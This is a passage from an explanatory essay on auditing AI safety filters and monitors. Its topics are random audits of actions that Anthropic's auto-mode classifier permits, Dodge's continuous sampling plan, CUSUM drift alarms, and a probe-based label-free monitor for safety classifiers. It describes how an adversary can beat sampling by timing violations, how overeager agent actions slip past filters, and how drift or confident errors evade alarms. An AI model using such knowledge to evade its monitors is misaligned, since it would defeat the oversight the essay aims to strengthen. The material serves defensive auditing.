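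Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may be doing different work. A random sample of permitted actions wouldn't remove that difference, but it would give the elusion rate for the work people do in auto mode.

The need for consent would limit a random audit too. A company with confidential code is probably less likely to share its data, and its agents may have access to more valuable systems. Suppose consenting accounts produce 40% of all permitted actions and have one miss per 10,000 actions, while the other accounts have three. The overall rate is then 2.2 per 10,000, but sampling more actions from the consenting accounts would only give a more precise estimate of their own rate of one per 10,000. Customers who won't share their data could run the audit themselves and report how many actions they reviewed and how many misses they found.

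### What a random audit would need

Neither Anthropic's accounts of auto mode nor Pereira's accounts of SafeChat give the size and result of a random sample of permitted cases. Such an audit would be large but possible. If one permitted action in 10,000 is a miss, an auditor needs about 30,000 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, by the detection formula). Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take 100 misses, or about a million reviews.

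These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every miss. With 80% recall, the 30,000 becomes about 37,500, and with the 13.6% that the paid testers achieved, it becomes about 220,000. An auditor can measure a reviewer's recall by planting known overeager actions in the sample, as the vendor did with the testers.

A language model could do most of the reading. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, a sample of 30,000 would yield about 120 false alarms, and people could recheck these and the roughly three real misses in a few days. The reviewer should preferably be a different model from the filter, and it would need to see the whole conversation, because most of the misses Anthropic examined depended on consent.

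An auditor can do better by sampling the two stages separately. The table covers a million hypothetical actions that reach the classifier, of which 600 are assumed to be overeager. It uses the miss rates from Anthropic's 52 real cases and the false alarm rates from its 10,000 real actions. At these rates, the overall elusion rate is about one in 10,000.

| Outcome | Actions | Overeager actions | Rate |
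|---|---|---|---|
| First stage permits | 914,500 | 40 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Second stage clears | 81,000 | 62 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Blocked | 4,500 | 498 | 1 in 9 |

The second stage clears less than a tenth of the permitted actions, but these contain most of the misses. A uniform sample of 30,000 permitted actions would contain about three misses. Under the square-root rule from YouTube's case, the sample would include about 22,000 actions cleared by the first stage and 8,000 cleared by the second. It would contain about seven misses, and its estimate of the overall rate would have a standard error 18% smaller than the uniform sample's.

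Like YouTube's lowest-risk stratum, the first group has to stay in the sample despite its low rate. At a rate of one error in 23,000, an auditor would have to review nearly 70,000 first-stage permits for a 95% chance of finding an error, so they might have to pool several weeks of samples. The actions that skip the classifier need a separate sample because the table doesn't cover them.

Anthropic could begin with its own staff, who use auto mode by default. It already logs misbehaviour by their agents and has sampled 10,000 of those agents' actions to measure false alarms. Checking the permitted actions in that sample for misses would cover a third of the 30,000 reviews without customers' consent being needed.

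## Detecting drift and changing the sampling rate in response

A single audit, such as a check of 30,000 actions that auto mode permitted, gives the elusion rate for one stretch of traffic. The rate may drift as users find new ways past the filter. An auditor has to keep sampling to notice this, and has to decide how many more cases to review once misses appear. Factory inspectors had a workable method for making that decision by the 1940s.

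### Dodge's plan for a production line

In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time. Its aim, according to Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, was to hold the percentage of defective goods among those accepted to a prescribed low figure. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the rules. Applied to permitted cases, they are:

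1. Review every case until i cases in a row are clean.
2. Then review only a random fraction f of cases.
3. When a reviewer finds a miss, go back to step 1.

The share of cases that reviewers read under this plan depends on the elusion rate p. A run of i cases is clean with probability (1 − p)^i, so a full review needs 1/(1 − p)^i attempts on average, and every attempt but the last ends in a miss. The average number of misses in a full review is therefore 1/(1 − p)^i − 1. Dividing by p gives the number of cases reviewed. In the sampling phase, reviewers read 1/p cases on average before they find a miss, while 1/(fp) cases go by. Adding up the cases read in both phases and dividing by all the cases that passed gives the average share reviewed:

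f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The table uses f = 1% and i = 1,000. The last column is the elusion rate after reviewers remove the misses they find.

| Elusion rate | Share of cases reviewed | Elusion rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.10% |
| 0.36% | 27% | 0.26% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.004% |

The plan changes a good filter's output very little, and when the filter is bad, human reviewers in effect replace it. The share of cases that are still misses after review peaks between these extremes, at 0.26%, when the elusion rate is about 0.36%. Dodge called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*.

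Dodge chose f by setting a limit on the chance of overlooking a sudden deterioration. By the detection formula, if the elusion rate jumps to 0.5%, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one miss within the next 60,000 permitted cases. The filter in the running example permits that many in about an hour and a half.

### What the plan takes for granted

Dodge's limit holds for a process in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as each item having the same probability of being defective, independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a different limit holds without this assumption. By the formula Hryniewicz gives, that limit is 9% with these settings, about 34 times Dodge's.

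An opponent reaches that limit by sending only harmless cases during full review and only violations during sampling. On average, 99 violations get through before reviewers sample one, and the opponent must then send 1,000 harmless cases, so 99 of every 1,100 cases are missed violations. Hryniewicz cites a description of this opponent as an omniscient "evil demon" and considers the conditions hardly realistic. But spammers might be able to follow this strategy in part if full review visibly delayed their posts.

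The plan also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only 30% of misses, like the second readers of smear tests, an elusion rate of 0.5% looks to them like 0.15%. They therefore review 4% of cases instead of 60%, and overlook most of the misses in that 4%. About 0.49% of cases remain undetected misses, nearly twice the supposed limit. False alarms cause unnecessary review. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless case in 200 will keep about 60% of the traffic under review even if the filter misses nothing.

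The other unstated requirement is spare review capacity. In the running example, at an elusion rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read about 26,000 cases a day and switch to full review about ten times a day, for a few minutes each time. If the rate rose to 0.5%, they would have to read almost 600,000 cases a day. A language model could take on that load at short notice, but its false alarms would then matter much more.

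Hryniewicz considers the frequent switching the plan's weakest point, because one defect is enough to trigger a full inspection. In a later version by Dodge and Torrey, inspectors return to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. Other versions add intermediate sampling rates, so inspectors might go from 1% to 5% after a few defects and to 100% only after several more. Intermediate rates seem to suit a large filter better, because its operator could seldom review everything. The auditor can still estimate the elusion rate when the sampling rate changes, provided the misses are reweighted, as Pinterest does.

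### Adding up small excesses

Dodge's rule reacts to a single miss, which is too sensitive if a normal day's sample contains several. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 permitted cases a day from the running example and find two misses on average. The auditor wants to know quickly if the elusion rate doubles, which would raise the average to four. But even without a doubling, one day in seven has four or more misses, so one such day is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

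A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of misses in excess of a fixed daily allowance. Each day the auditor adds the number of misses found, subtracts the allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

The allowance comes from comparing how likely the day's count is under each of the two rates. If the normal average is a and the worrying one is b, a day with x misses adds x × ln(b/a) − (b − a) to the log-likelihood ratio. Dividing by ln(b/a) gives x minus an allowance of (b − a)/ln(b/a). Here the allowance is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, which the auditor can round to 3.

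In the following run, the elusion rate doubles after day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses found | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The alarm goes off on day 8 with a threshold of 5 and on day 10 with a threshold of 7. No single day looks extreme, since even six misses in a day happen about once every 60 days when nothing has changed.

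The next table compares these thresholds with simpler rules applied to each day separately. It assumes that misses occur independently and that the total is zero when the rate doubles.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more misses in one day | 220 days | 9 days |
| Running total reaches 5 | 190 days | 5 days |
| 8 or more misses in one day | 910 days | 20 days |
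| Running total reaches 7 | 890 days | 7 days |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 makes false alarms nearly five times rarer but delays detection by about two days. During those two days, the filter lets through almost 2,000 more violations than it would have before the drift. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm those violations do and how long it takes to investigate an alarm.

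Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, point out that the likelihood ratio requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. The auditor can get the first from past audits but has to guess the second. The chart above is set up to detect a doubling of the miss rate. If the rate rises by only half, to three misses a day, the total doesn't tend to grow, and the alarm may take several weeks. Pinterest's weekly comparison doesn't require such a guess, but it can fail to detect a slow rise because it compares only two weeks at a time.

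After an alarm, the auditor can draw a larger sample instead of reviewing everything. In a sample of 20,000 permitted cases, reviewers would expect to find about 20 misses if the miss rate is unchanged and about 40 if it has doubled, so the sample will usually show which is true. Reviewers should also relabel some older cases to check whether the alarm came from a change in labelling or policy like Meta's.

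### An alarm that doesn't need labels

Checking 2,000 cases a day costs money and leaves nearly all the traffic unchecked. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks every case without labelling any of them. It is designed for safety classifiers, which classify a user's prompt and a language model's response, taken together, as safe or unsafe.

Sandoval and Topcu's method adds two small statistical models, called *probes*, to an existing classifier, one for the cases it permits and one for those it blocks. Each probe reads the classifier's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, and estimates the probability that the verdict is right under the operator's own policy. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. Sandoval and Topcu expected separate probes to work better because each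 group contains only one kind of error, either harmful cases that were permitted or harmless cases that were blocked. Separate probes did work better in all 60 paired comparisons.

The monitor keeps two counts for permitted cases and the same two for blocked cases. The first covers verdicts with an estimated chance of error above 50%, which the system reverses, and the second covers all verdicts with an estimated chance above 5%. Each count feeds a running total of log-likelihood ratios that works like the CUSUM above, with normal rates estimated from the first 2,000 cases. Sandoval and Topcu set the thresholds by replaying clean traffic thousands of times, accepting up to a 30% chance of a false alarm in 19,000 cases.

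An alarm starts a cycle of audits and repairs:

1. The operator labels 300 cases drawn from the current mix of old and new traffic.
2. Some of these labels go towards retraining the probes, and the rest towards recalibrating their probabilities. The classifier itself doesn't change.
3. The updated system judges a separate set of 300 labelled cases. It passes if its recall is no more than 5 percentage points below the level before the drift, and the share of harmless cases it blocks is no more than 5 points above.
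4. If it fails, the operator labels another 300 cases and tries again, up to four times.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, the operator retrains the classifier.

Labelling the current mix matters because a sample of old traffic would contain hardly any of the new violations, and a sample of only new violations would not show how the update affects ordinary cases. Sandoval and Topcu controlled the mix in the experiments, so they knew it exactly. The operators of a live service wouldn't know the mix, but a random sample of recent traffic would have roughly the right proportions.

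### What the experiments found

Sandoval and Topcu first tested the probes as a way to correct verdicts. They used three classifiers and two public datasets of prompts and responses, PKU-SafeRLHF with 16,422 pairs and WildGuardMix with 11,708. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, applied the operator's policy to supply the correct answers. The probes raised agreement with those answers in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, and caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe cases the classifiers had permitted.

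Some of the gain depends on trusting the reviewer. GPT-5-Nano, the reviewer, disagreed with the human labels on 7% of WildGuardMix. The WildGuard classifier's agreement with those labels fell from 98.7% to 95.7% after the correction. Correcting a filter towards the reviewer makes it worse when the filter already matches human judgement better than the reviewer does.

The test of the alarm used one classifier, Meta's Llama-Guard-3, and traffic from WildGuardMix. The probes were trained without ten categories of harm. Each category then had ten runs, in which its share of otherwise clean traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 cases. The monitor raised the alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 cases from the new category had arrived.

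On traffic with no new category, the monitor gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs. All 90 runs reused one stream of traffic, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 90 independent streams. At the same false alarm rate, the operator of the filter in the running example would get about eight false alarms a day and would need a much higher threshold.

The repair cycle succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels, including 300 for the acceptance test. When Sandoval and Topcu allowed as many labels as the dataset could supply, up to 3,720, the number of successes rose to 87, but the extra labels made little difference to most of the unsuccessful repairs.

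These counts are noisier than they look because the acceptance test is small. One test set of 300 cases contained only 47 unsafe ones. If recall was 81% before the drift, the pass mark is 76%. A repair that fully restores recall then has about a one in six chance of failing, and one that leaves recall ten points lower has about a one in four chance of passing. Each attempt also uses the same 300 cases, so repeated attempts give the system more chances to pass by luck.

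Sandoval and Topcu ran into this problem when they tried the last resort, retraining the classifier, in one episode where the repair had failed with 3,720 labels. Retraining raised the classifier's own recall by about 6 points but also made it block more harmless cases, and refitting the probes brought that number back down. But on a larger set of 2,820 cases, the repaired probes passed with the original classifier too. Sandoval and Topcu accept that the experiment doesn't show retraining was necessary.

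Many of the successful repairs may not have been necessary either. In 35 of the 79, the old probes had recall at least as high as the new ones on the same test cases. The monitor had correctly detected a change in the traffic, but in those episodes the change seems to have caused little loss of recall that updating the probes could reverse.

All the drift was simulated, with one new category at a time, in single exchanges in English. The method needs access to the classifier's internal state, which companies that rent a classifier over the internet usually don't have. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the classifier's confidence score, overall agreement fell by at most about 5 points, but the probes caught far fewer misses because the classifier had permitted many of those cases with high confidence.

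### When the scores and the accuracy disagree

A label-free alarm detects changes in a signal that usually accompanies errors, such as the wording of messages or the classifier's confidence. It gives a false alarm when the signal changes but accuracy doesn't, and it misses any change in accuracy that leaves the signal the same.

Sandoval and Topcu's comparison includes a clear case of the first failure. They adapted a published method that counts low-confidence cases and set its thresholds to the same allowance as their own method's. It raised the alarm in all 90 runs on clean traffic because of ordinary variation in the share of low-confidence cases, which rose from 6.1% in the material used to set the threshold to 7.3% in the traffic that followed.

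A simpler comparison of confidence scores, using a standard test of whether two distributions differ, did much better. It detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4% instead of 11.5%, and gave no false alarms. For an operator who only wants an alarm, this seems at least as good as the probes, and it doesn't require access to the classifier's internal state. The reason to use the probes is that they can correct verdicts.

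Ackerman and colleagues give examples of drift that an alarm based on confidence scores can miss. They trained image classifiers without one category, then added pictures from that category to the test traffic, which the classifiers were bound to get wrong. In an example with photographs of animals and vehicles, the confidence scores barely changed when 4% of the pictures were of the missing kind. The alarm became reliable, meaning it went off in at least half of the runs, only at 7%. A filter's elusion rate could rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and still be well below both figures.

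In a well-known example, a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda with about 60% confidence. After researchers added some noise to the picture, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with over 99% confidence. An alarm triggered by low confidence would miss this error, because the classifier's confidence rose.

The probes have the same weakness. If their probabilities are accurate for the current traffic, adding them up gives a good estimate of the number of misses. Suppose they give 10,000 permitted cases an average 0.1% chance of being misses, for a total of ten. If users then start posting 50 violations to which the probes give near-zero probabilities, the estimate stays near ten when the true number is 60. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that drift reduces the accuracy the estimate depends on. A policy change is worse, because it makes some old verdicts wrong without changing the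 cases or their scores.

In a further experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several harm categories one after another and updated the monitor's baseline of normal traffic after each repair. In two of the five sequences, the last category (fraud in one, material harm in the other) raised no alarm, although the monitor had detected both every time in clean traffic. By then, earlier categories made up 54% and 43% of the baseline, respectively. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the new cases were doing any harm.

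A random labelled sample would have answered that question. Sampling can be slow to detect drift, as the CUSUM delays show, and its accuracy depends on the reviewers, but it measures misses directly. An operator can sensibly combine the two, using the label-free alarm to decide when to label more cases and labelling a small random sample every day, whether or not the alarm goes off. Dodge's plan has the same safeguard, since its sampling rate never falls below f.

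### Keeping training cases out of the measurement

The misses that an audit finds are valuable for retraining the filter because they are cases it got wrong. They are also the obvious cases for testing whether the retraining worked, but each miss can be used for only one of these purposes.

Suppose an audit of 100,000 permitted cases finds 100 misses, and engineers retrain the filter on all of them. The new filter might flag 95 of those 100 because it has learned their wording, but only 30 of every 100 similar violations it has not seen. An auditor who reuses the old sample will conclude that the elusion rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.005%, when a fresh sample would show a fall to about 0.07%.

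The remedy is to assign cases at random to training or measurement before the engineers see them, and never to move them afterwards. Sandoval and Topcu give each labelled case a fixed role, keep the acceptance set out of all training and never audit the same case twice. In their tests of the probes, they also keep all responses to the same prompt on the same side of the split. An auditor of messages should do the same with near-copies, because a filter trained on one copy of a spam message will easily detect the others.

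A fair test needs more than the old filter's misses, even ones that engineers have never seen. The old filter's recall on its own misses is zero by definition, so nearly any change will look like progress. In the running example, a new filter might catch 60% of the 990 old misses but miss 10% of the 8,000 violations that the old one flagged, which would lower recall from 89% to 87%. The measurement set therefore also needs violations that the old filter caught, and harmless cases to reveal new false alarms. When Sandoval and Topcu retrained their classifier, they checked it on 1,290 cases from outside the episode. Between four and eight correct verdicts became wrong, and about as many wrong ones became correct.

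The measurement set becomes less reliable if engineers keep using it to choose between versions of the filter, for the same reason that lawyers need a fresh sample after revising a language model's instructions. It also goes out of date as users change their behaviour. The auditor can avoid both problems by measuring each released version on a new random sample and then giving the engineers the previous sample for training. Misses found through user complaints can go straight to the engineers, since they are no use for estimating the elusion rate.
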